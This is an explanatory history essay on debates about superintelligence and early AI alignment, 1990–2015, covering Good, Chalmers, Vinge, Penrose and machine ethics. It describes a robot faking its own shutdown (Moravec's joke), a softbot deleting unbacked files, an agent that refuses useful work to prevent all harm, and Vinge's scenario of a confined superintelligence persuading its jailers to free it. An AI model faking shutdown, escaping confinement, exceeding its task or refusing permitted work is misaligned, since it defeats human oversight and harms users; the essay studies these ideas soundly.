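# How disputes between AI practitioners, philosophers and futurists shaped early thinking on AI alignment, 1990–2015

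## Who was arguing, and about what?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its designers, or humanity at large, intend. The problem is older than its name. Between 1990 and 2015, three groups argued about it and about whether machines would ever be powerful enough for it to matter. AI practitioners built AI systems or did technical research on them, academic philosophers analyzed the arguments, and futurists, many of them outside universities, wrote about where technology was heading over decades or centuries. They debated on mailing lists, on television, in journals and at conferences. Much of the debate concerned the idea that machines might design better machines, which would design still better ones, until they far exceeded human intelligence. Each group had different grounds for claiming credibility, and those grounds may have affected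 which questions people studied.

### Good's argument

The usual starting point is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can.

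Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out a step that Good left implicit. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than any human, then it can produce something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

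The argument depends on further assumptions. One is that intelligence can be compared between systems, which David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, openly assumed for simplicity. Another is that each machine does what it is capable of, without being stopped by war, shortage or a deliberate decision. The argument also does not specify how large each improvement must be. If each is half as large as the one before, the machines improve for ever, but the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, and few people would call that an explosion.

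Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition. Burden et al. (2023) include it in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, but Chalmers ended his quotation just before it, as did Awret (2012) in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on Chalmers's article. Chalmers was hardly evading the issue, since he discussed control at length elsewhere in the same article, but readers who know Good only from the shorter quotation miss his warning.

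The mathematician Alan Turing had worried about this before Good. In 1951 he asked where humans would stand if machines thought more intelligently than they did, even if people could still turn off the power "at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Good added the idea of a loop in which machines design machines.

### Whether, how fast, and with what values

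Good's few sentences raise three separate questions. The first is whether superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, will ever exist. The second is how fast machines would improve once they could design better ones. The third is what such a machine would value. Good's premises don't address this last question, because a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't tell us the goals of either.

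People can combine the answers in almost any way. Someone may expect superintelligence after centuries of slow work, or expect it suddenly and trust it to be kind. When it will arrive is a separate question. Chalmers noted that Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That prediction failed, which counts against Good as a forecaster but hardly affects the argument that machines could repeatedly design better machines.

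Speed caused particular confusion because runaway progress could take two forms. Machines get cleverer in Good's version, but they need only get faster in what Chalmers called a "speed explosion". Chalmers credited that argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quoted a compact 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute to work on safe advanced AI. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and machines become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers said, though it may still allow a very large increase in speed. Yudkowsky later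 marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

Forethought's later *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop into improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, where Good had treated "the design of machines" as one activity. These improvements happen at very different speeds, since new software takes the least time to arrive and new chip factories take the most.

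The word "singularity" made all this harder to follow. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in a 1983 opinion article and gave it wider currency with an essay in 1993; the inventor Ray Kurzweil then put it in the title of a popular book in 2005. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), as the Singularity Institute is now called, Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools:

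- "Accelerating change", which Chalmers associates with Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself. In its strong form the school adds that progress follows smooth curves, so that one can forecast it.
- "Event horizon", associated with Vinge, refers to a point beyond which prediction fails.
- "Intelligence explosion" is Good's loop.

The first two meanings are hard to reconcile, because one describes a smooth curve that anyone can extend and the other a future that nobody can foresee. Chalmers used the word only for Good's loop, whether or not speed or intelligence went to infinity, so refuting Kurzweil's curves did not answer Chalmers.

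### Three ways of asking to be believed

Practitioners mostly claimed credibility by pointing to systems they had built and tested. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the example of the Roomba, a floor-cleaning robot from his former company iRobot. It copes with rearranged furniture and circles wherever its sensors detect dirt, but it treats a person as another obstacle and has no concept of a house. Brooks concluded that a machine capable of malevolence was probably centuries away, and he described the prominent people who were worried as "in tech but not AI".

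The Roomba is good evidence of what robots lacked in 2014 but much weaker evidence for "centuries", and Brooks himself gave a reason for doubt. He cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. Brooks took this to mean that everyone was guessing, which would include practitioners.

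Philosophers offered explicit premises. Chalmers set out the case for superintelligence as a numbered argument so that readers could see "just what opponents need to deny". His claim to credibility rested on the argument being valid, meaning that its conclusion follows if its premises are true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to say which premise is false, no matter who made the argument. But validity does not show that the premises are true. In his reply to his commentators, also called *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers described his own guesses about how long it would take to simulate a brain as "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

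Futurists relied on trends, scenarios and sometimes a forecasting record. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argued that the price and capacity of information technology follow predictable exponential curves, then graded the 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct" (together 86 percent), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

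Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and those he counted as "essentially correct" included things he thought were still a few years away. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objected to the looseness of such forecasts. In 2005, Kurzweil had said that computers would disappear by 2010, but the magazine pointed out that under a definition loose enough to make this true, they had disappeared before he said it. If one accepts the 86 percent figure, his good record on devices and computing costs is some reason to trust his other forecasts about them. But Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, and hardware trends don't measure progress on that.

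The three claims were therefore useful for different questions. Experience with robots helped people estimate how far away capable machines were, and trend data helped them estimate how quickly the components would improve. Neither helped much in predicting what a superintelligent machine would value, because no such machine existed to test and no trend data tracked machines' goals. Arguments could at least address that question, although nobody could check the conclusions against a working system.

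### People who belonged to two groups

The groups overlapped. Chalmers, for example, took his first degree in pure mathematics. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a research assistant at Indiana University's Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition from 1989 to 1993, and his publications from 1990 include technical papers on neural networks. He began to think about an intelligence explosion while working at Indiana in the AI laboratory of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

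Hans Moravec is the clearest case of a practitioner who was also a futurist. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography* records that he earned his doctorate in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that took about five hours to cross a cluttered obstacle course. He later ran a mobile robot laboratory and in 1988 published *Mind Children*, a book about the future of robot and human intelligence. On his university home page, *Hans Moravec*, he predicted "Fully intelligent robots before 2050".

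Even people with experience building robots disagreed about when machines would become fully intelligent. Moravec and Brooks had both spent their careers on mobile robots and knew how badly the machines performed, but Moravec expected full intelligence within about half a century, while Brooks spoke of centuries.

Who belonged to which group was open to dispute. Chalmers listed Kurzweil among the eight AI researchers who had commented on his article. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had drawn the line elsewhere. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a report on a panel the society convened, Horvitz and Selman (2009) introduced the members as "leading AI researchers" and gave Kurzweil's writings as the best expression of the utopian view. They said the panel was sceptical of the radical views of "futurists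 and science-fiction authors". Good had complained about the association with science fiction more than forty years earlier, finding it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" (reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

### The main exchanges, 1990–2015

- 1990: The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints commentaries, one of them by Chalmers, on the physicist Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, a book against the idea that computers could think as people do.
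- 1992: The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad organises a long e-mail discussion on what computation is.
- 1993: Vinge publishes his essay on the coming singularity.
- 1996: Chalmers argues for the possibility of an intelligence explosion on Australian television, in a discussion with Brooks and another AI researcher, Doug Lenat.
- 1998: The economist Robin Hanson gathers comments on Vinge's idea from scientists, writers and philosophers and puts them online.
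- 1999 and 2000: Hofstadter holds symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana and Stanford.
- 2008: Yudkowsky and Hanson debate on a shared blog how sudden an intelligence explosion would be.
- 2009: The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar, California, in February. Six members present its work at IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) in July, and an interim report follows in August.
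- 2010–2012: The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* publishes Chalmers's article, then 26 commentaries and his reply.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. In November Brooks tells readers to relax.
- 2015: AI researchers and people worried about AI meet in Puerto Rico in January. The website Edge asks its contributors what they think about machines that think, and Brooks is among those who answer.

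In the 2010–2012 exchange, a journal published a target article, an editor collected criticism of it, and the author answered the critics in print. Awret, the guest editor, recalled agreeing on the plan with Chalmers at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Awret sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, futurists, science-fiction writers, biologists and others, and the invited and submitted pieces filled two issues.

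The format is convenient for historians because it gets people who seldom read one another to write about the same subject at the same time. It also gives the author a good deal of power. Chalmers chose the questions and had the last word. He said he would concentrate on the commentaries that engaged his article in detail, so a commentator who thought the whole question misplaced could expect a shorter answer.

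### What the records leave out

Documents of this kind show who answered whom, what reasons people gave in public and when a term came into use, but they are much less reliable on what people thought. Horvitz and Selman mention several months of discussion by e-mail and telephone before the Asilomar meeting. Their report reproduces none of that discussion. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, including the two chairs, but the report describes their scepticism only as an "overall" view, without names. It also doesn't identify the panelists who wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly.

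People who stayed away are even harder to count. The philosophers Ned Block, Paul Churchland and Hubert Dreyfus were reported in advance to have agreed to write for the Chalmers symposium, but none of them is among the contributors, and the published issues don't explain why. The printed text also doesn't always match what its author meant to say. After a miscommunication with the editors, the journal ran a faulty draft by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the sharpest critics, who put a corrected version on his own website.

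Publication dates can also mislead. In *The Varieties of Computation*, Chalmers (2012) traced his paper on the foundations of cognitive science back to Harnad's e-mail discussion of 1992, but the symposium on that paper appeared almost twenty years after he wrote it. Influence is even harder to date. Chalmers remembered the intelligence explosion as his own idea, but added that others had probably influenced him, since he had certainly come across *Mind Children*.

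A search of the older material for "alignment" alone would miss most of the argument. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recounts that researchers took up "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems such as self-driving car crashes, and that "AI alignment" came into use at about the same time. Before then, the same concerns went under other names, including "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humans, and "machine ethics", the study of how machines might make or respect moral judgements.

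## What did universities study while superintelligence was a fringe subject?

In the 1990s, the argument about AI that educated readers were most likely to encounter was over whether a computer could think at all. The best-known critics of the idea were John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, both philosophers at Berkeley, and Penrose, who followed *The Emperor's New Mind* with *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994. The debate reached well beyond academic journals. In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, published in the *New York Review of Books*, Searle (1995) discussed *Shadows of the Mind* alongside books by Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A few academics also worked on how machines ought to behave, but they mostly had machines of modest ability in mind.

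### Three objections to thinking machines

Searle published his Chinese Room argument in 1980 against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* ranks it among the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. Searle imagines himself alone in a room with a computer program written out as instructions. People slip Chinese characters under the door, and he follows the instructions to pass other characters back. To the people outside, someone in the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle understands none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he based his case on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean).

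Searle grants that the Chinese room gives good answers. His argument concerns what goes on inside the room, so his conclusion would be the same whether the instructions produced sound or lethal medical advice. He did draw a conclusion about goals in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where he argued that computers have no real desires and so can't be motivated to harm anyone. That is reassuring only if harm requires desire in Searle's sense, and a chess program can beat people without any such desire to win.

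Dreyfus doubted that machines would even behave intelligently. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) updated a critique he had first published as a book twenty years before. He held that human expertise depends mainly on informal and unconscious processes, while AI researchers were trying to write knowledge down as symbols and rules. In a lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), he identified the obstacle as the problem of common-sense knowledge, the vast background of ordinary facts that people use without stating them. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he accepted that a list of AI's failures doesn't show intelligent machines to be impossible, but he challenged optimists to explain how a programmer could either supply the human context or do without it. AI researchers took him seriously enough to answer, and in 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews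 of the book and a response under the book's title.

Dreyfus's objection also applies to machine goals. If nobody can spell out the context of human life for a computer, then nobody can spell out what people value, since that is part of the context. He had little reason to pursue this implication because he thought the same gap would keep machines from being intelligent, so he did not expect a machine to be very capable and still ignorant of human values.

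Penrose objected that human mathematicians can see truths no computer could establish, so the brain must do something no computer can imitate. He looked for the explanation in undiscovered physics, perhaps acting in tiny structures inside cells called microtubules.

### Nine critics and a theorem

*Psyche*, a journal of research on consciousness, published reviews of *Shadows of the Mind* in 1995 and Penrose's long reply in January 1996. Three of the nine commentators worked in AI: John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field; McDermott of Yale; and Moravec. Chalmers and Tim Maudlin were philosophers. The others were the logician Solomon Feferman, the psychologist Bernard Baars, the vision scientist Stanley Klein and Daryl McCullough, who wrote about the logic. Penrose (1996) observed that they had concentrated on the logical half of his book and had written little about the physics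 and almost nothing about the biology.

The logic starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Take any consistent formal system F, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), that is true but that F cannot prove. Penrose used this in more than one way, and he was surprised that only Chalmers had dealt with what he considered his central new argument. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, simplified it roughly as follows:

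1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning, and that I know this. In short, "I am F".
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So I know that F is sound, and that F′ is sound too, where F′ is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. Sound systems are consistent, so I know that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But once I know that I am F, F′ is all that I am. I have therefore established something that I cannot establish, so the supposition was false.

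Chalmers found this argument much better than earlier ones of its kind and admitted that he saw no immediate decisive answer to it. After discussions with McCullough, he concluded that the flaw was in step 2. He showed that a reasoner who is completely certain of its own consistency runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a computer.

The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G", which anyone with ordinary arithmetic can construct. The reasoner argues: "If I believed G, I would know that I believed it. I would also accept what follows from G, that I don't believe it. That would make me inconsistent, and I am certain that I'm not. So I don't believe G. But that is what G means, so G is true." The reasoner now believes G and is therefore inconsistent. Since this argument doesn't use the supposition "I am F", Penrose was wrong to blame that supposition for his contradiction.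 Chalmers concluded that we may be sound, but we can't know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose answered that the paradox came from letting the reasoner make claims of every kind. His own argument used only claims that a particular computation never stops. A reasoner limited to such claims can trust itself without paradox, he said, because the paradoxical sentence is not among them. His example was an idealised system more powerful than any computer. If he is right, self-trust is at least possible for a mind that isn't a computer. He would still have to show that human mathematicians are entitled to trust themselves, and an opponent can deny that they are.

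The AI researchers had evidence against it. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody exposed the error in print until 1890. McDermott argued that the mathematical community as a whole held contradictory views for those eleven years. He therefore accepted that people don't do mathematics with a provably sound procedure, but found this harmless because it left open the prospect of algorithms "just as good, and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

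The participants also argued about who was competent to speak. Feferman found technical errors and worried about "slapdash scholarship" outside Penrose's own field, while McCarthy, McDermott and Baars complained that he had neglected the relevant literature. Penrose conceded the errors, explained that he did most of his thinking alone, and asked readers to judge the reasoning on its merits. On the whole they did, even those who thought him ill-read, though it helped that he was one of the most famous physicists alive.

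The AI side was modest about its progress. McDermott remarked that AI had seemed closer to a general theory of mind thirty years earlier than it did in 1995. Researchers in that position had reason to argue that AI was possible before worrying about what would happen if it succeeded.

Some academic papers mentioned machines' goals in passing. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, listed what a robot that reasons in logic should be able to observe about itself, including its intentions and the structure of its goals. He didn't discuss what the goals should be. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, continued a dialogue from Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* in which a human uses a secret control to shut down a deranged robot. In Moravec's version, the robot was only pretending to be off, and it has kept Penrose alive for ages out of "fondness"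 and gratitude. Moravec was joking, and his serious point was about the limits of human intuition, but he had imagined superhuman machines that could fake their own shutdown and had simply made them kind.

### Zombies at MIT

The dispute was still unsettled about five years after Penrose's reply, when Calculemus' *Introduction to this Issue*, an online guide to the symposium, reported no new fact or argument that would change the state of the debate. On November 30, 2006, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked seventy years since Turing's founding paper on computation with a debate between Kurzweil and David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Brooks, who then directed MIT's AI laboratory, moderated. According to KurzweilAI's transcript, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), he asked whether people could build conscious machines or only "superintelligent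 zombies". Philosophers use "zombie" to mean something that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.

Gelernter thought a conscious machine might be possible but that software alone would almost certainly never produce one. He argued that a person can carry out a program's instructions by hand without creating a new consciousness, and that a computer running the program doesn't create one either, because there is no logical difference between the two. Kurzweil recognised this as a version of the Chinese Room. He replied that a program able to hold a real conversation would be immensely complex, and that consciousness could emerge from such complexity, though he conceded that no instrument could detect consciousness without built-in philosophical assumptions. Gelernter saw no reason to expect consciousness to emerge even from billions of processes. MIT News reported that Brooks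 disagreed with both of them.

Kurzweil noted that law and ethics rest on the suffering of conscious beings, so consciousness matters a great deal to how people should treat machines. It matters much less to what machines would do to people, because a superintelligent zombie by definition does whatever its conscious twin would do. When Gelernter discussed whether such machines were desirable, he began with the worry that people might come to prefer a robot from Wal-Mart to their neighbours.

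### "Do no harm" as a planning problem

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) opens with an accident that is plainly harmful whether or not programs can be conscious. A user tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it obeys by deleting irreplaceable documents that it never backed up. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, AI researchers at the University of Washington, wanted a similar law that a program could compute.

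Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that receive a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and search for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. They added two sorts of constraint, one for safety and one for tidiness. Under the safety constraint, *dont-disturb(C)*, if the statement C is true in the initial state W₀, it must stay true in every later state W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ, even if this prevents the planner from achieving the user's goal. Under the tidiness constraint, *restore(C)*, C only has to be true again in the final state Wₙ, and the planner may ignore the constraint if the user's goal requires otherwise. For instance, a softbot might unpack compressed files to search them, so long as it compresses them again afterwards.

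For the disk, the user could forbid the softbot to disturb this statement, for every file f: "f is on the backup tape, or f exists." Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. Before adding any action to the plan, it compares the action's effects with the constraints, and here it finds that the deletion breaks the rule unless the file is on tape. Weld and Etzioni gave it four possible responses:

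- Disavow: carry on if the effect was already true at the start. That fails, because paper.tex exists.
- Confront: if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, prevent the condition. Deletion has no such condition.
- Evade: make the constraint true in another way, here by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

So the softbot either backs up the file or frees the space elsewhere. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. The rules also can't contradict one another, because they forbid only new damage, so a softbot that does nothing obeys all of them.

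The guarantee holds in a very simple world, where the agent knows every relevant fact, nothing but the agent changes anything and every action works as described. Weld and Etzioni listed these assumptions and called for research on relaxing them. They also saw a problem with the second half of Asimov's law. In a small, early example of a well-meant instruction leading a machine to a result nobody wanted, an agent ordered to prevent all harm might refuse useful work and spend its time watching for danger.

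They considered giving the agent a utility function, a score for every possible state of the world, but decided against it to save computing time. An agent with a utility function might have to examine every plan to find the best, while a planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that is good enough. Writers on superintelligence later distrusted the search for the best plan for a different reason.

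The paper's subtitle was "a call to arms". *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) answered the paper seven years later at a workshop on software agents.

### Teaching machines ethics

Weld and Etzioni left it to the user to define harm, whereas machine ethics researchers wanted machines to work out what was right. The phrase "machine ethics" goes back at least to 1987, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, quoted in *Machine ethics*, suggested that intelligent computers might require "a theory and practice of machine ethics". In the early 1990s James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, considered what a robot would need to follow each of the main philosophical theories of ethics. Most of the theories were too vague to program, and Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* still cites him on this difficulty.

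Machine ethics became a recognisable field at a symposium that AAAI held in autumn 2005. AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers, on topics such as a utilitarian household robot, the logic of obligation and the legal status of machines, and none has superintelligence in its title. The organisers included the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. *Machine Ethics*, a collection the two edited in 2011, distinguishes the field from ethics for people who use machines.

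With a colleague, Chris Armen, the Andersons built a program for one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The researchers used numbers to describe how far each option in a case would satisfy or violate each duty. They gave a learning program cases on which they believed medical ethicists agreed, and it looked for a general rule that fitted those judgements. Medicine suited the method because specialists agree about more cases in medical ethics than in most other areas of ethics.

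Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen wrote the field's best-known book, *Moral Machines*. They compared "top-down" designs, in which programmers start from a moral theory, with "bottom-up" designs, in which a machine acquires moral behaviour through learning or a process like evolution. They expected useful systems to need both.

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* raises an objection that would have been familiar to Dreyfus. It argues that the proposed systems are given the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Working those facts out from what a robot can see and hear may be the harder job.

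In *What Matters to a Machine?*, McDermott (2011) argued that automating ethical behaviour would require "solving all of AI" and that even this might not suffice. For him, a typical ethical dilemma is a case of temptation, in which someone knows what they ought to do but self-interest pulls them the other way. He thought a program that calculates which duty prevails could reason about such a conflict without ever being in one. The Andersons replied that few ethicists would accept this definition. They argued that a dilemma more often involves several possible actions and real doubt about which is right, and that a machine can help decide.

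The Andersons have the better case on the word "dilemma", since a doctor with nothing to gain can still face a hard choice. But McDermott's distinction matters for machines that act on their own. Unlike a program that only gives medical advice, which has no stake in its answer, a machine built to pursue a goal has something like an interest, and a moral rule may conflict with it.

Writers concerned with superintelligence thought simple moral rules would fail even if a machine followed them perfectly. The Andersons had also programmed a basic form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. For each possible action the program adds up the results for everyone affected:

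total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity might run from −2 for great displeasure to 2 for great pleasure, multiplied by duration in days. This formula works tolerably for someone choosing between two ordinary actions. But a machine powerful enough to invent its own options and carry them out would drug everyone. A happy ordinary year at an average intensity of 1 scores 365 per person, while a year of drugged bliss at intensity 2 scores 730, and the formula includes no penalty for drugging people.

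In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute argued in general terms that a powerful optimiser searches far more possibilities than whoever wrote a moral rule considered, so it is likely to find an extreme one that satisfies the rule and horrifies the person who wrote it. The Andersons didn't think utilitarianism was adequate either, because it can sacrifice one person's rights to the general good, and their use of several duties would block some of the worst results. But a balance of duties learned from cases of patients refusing treatment gives little guidance about actions very unlike those cases. The argument is sound for a powerful optimiser, but no one had such a machine, and a program that advised nurses was not going to become one.

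### Why so little contact?

Some people contributed to more than one of these lines of work. McDermott took part in the arguments over both machine minds and machine ethics. J. Storrs Hall, who had written about nanotechnology and the long-term future of AI, contributed a chapter to Anderson and Anderson (2011).

University researchers and people worried about superintelligence were far apart partly because they had different machines in mind. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011), a draft chapter for an academic handbook, discussed the ethics of near-term AI in one section and the safety of systems approaching human intelligence in another. Standards of evidence also differed. Weld and Etzioni could prove things about their planner, and the Andersons could compare a program's answers with those of ethicists, while people worried about superintelligence could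 offer only arguments.

The two sides met, for instance, at the 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) proposed that society should regulate the motives designers give to intelligent machines. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted the paper to the symposium, and the organisers rejected it but invited him to bring a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed poor reviewing and added that another paper on the practical challenges of intelligent machines had been treated the same way. He also criticised the technical approach of most participants, who wrote ethics as logic. He argued that a truly intelligent machine would learn its own model of the world from experience, and that what it learned might override the logic. He wanted designers to put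 ethics into the rewards from which the machine learned.

Hibbard was aggrieved, and he exaggerated when he said that only one paper on implementation had departed from logic, since another proposed to draw on statistics. The rejection also doesn't show that the reviewers objected to the subject, and the invitation to present a poster suggests some tolerance for it. Still, he had asked what a learning machine would be motivated to do, and no full paper at the field's first large meeting addressed that question.

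Funding would have had the same effect. The US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation (NSF) supported Weld and Etzioni, and the NSF later supported the Andersons. Both teams promised something useful with existing techniques. The Templeton Foundation, known for its interest in science and religion, sponsored the MIT event, whose advertised topics included "spiritual" machines.

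Machine ethics researchers also had a reputation to protect. Critics were already telling the Andersons that machine ethics was science fiction because no machine was sophisticated enough to need ethical restraint. The natural defence was to point to machines already in use. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that existing programs were making harmful decisions without any way to take the harm into account. He added that whether artificial moral agents would ever match biological ones was "a question for science fiction and futurism". By then, Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for about nine years, almost entirely outside universities.

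## How did futurists argue about the singularity outside universities?

Futurists mostly assumed that machines could think and asked when they would. Moravec's *Mind Children* gave them a way to estimate the date by comparing parts of a nervous system with programs that do the same job. In 2000, he illustrated the method with edge detection in images, where efficient code can replace a few hundred neurons. By this measure, a computer running a billion instructions a second had about as much computing power as a guppy's brain. Since computers were getting faster at a steady rate, futurists could estimate when they would match a human brain. The estimate depends on the level of comparison, however, and Kurzweil preferred to compare neuron by neuron, which requires more computing power to match the same brain.

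Vinge was a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady progress of hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*. Someone had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

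Vinge gave more precise dates than his evidence supported. He reported on an August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. That range, 2002 to 2032, was close to Vinge's own window. But one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected they fell short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap takes about 20 years to close and the second about 66. Vinge also expected "lots of false starts" in developing the software, even after the hardware was ready.

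### What Vinge claimed

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the break in history that would follow. In 1998, when critics pressed him, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than any before.

He argued for a sudden break by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out changes in the world, over generations. Humans can simulate them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace humans as humans had outpaced other animals.

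Vinge quoted Good's sentence about the last invention, including its condition that the machine be docile, but he didn't think the condition would hold. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule, had proposed confining such machines or binding them with rules. To argue that confinement would fail, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. Half a minute for the jailers would be about a year for the prisoner, enough time to think up "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. Vinge also expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He offered no evidence for this, although a year later Weld and Etzioni's softbot did lose a little capability in this way when it had to refuse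 a task.

He also said what would prove him wrong. If Penrose or Searle was right, or if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

### Thirty-four invitations

Vinge's idea became a common topic among people interested in the future, but Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment in writing. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing and other biological limits.

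The thirteen included three science-fiction writers (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick), two philosophers (Bostrom and Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement), the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen, and Yudkowsky. Hanson had also invited Moravec, Good, Marvin Minsky (one of the founders of AI research), the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and Gunther Stent, whose book on the end of progress Vinge treated as the main alternative to his own forecast. None of them is among the people Vinge answered. Hanson didn't record their reasons, so their absence is poor evidence that they despised the subject. But it left a discussion of machine intelligence and economic growth with only one economist, Hanson himself, and nobody who ran an AI laboratory.

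### Could anyone see past it?

Vinge had written that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he liked to say that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He told the commenters that people he talked to usually doubted that machines could ever equal humans. The commenters mostly set that question aside and disputed his claim that the future was opaque.

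Hanson thought the goldfish comparison wrongly assumed a single scale of intelligence on which nobody can understand those far above them. In his view, goldfish don't understand us because they can't handle abstract ideas at all. Humans can, and they have sciences of mind to help them, so they should be able to grasp a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

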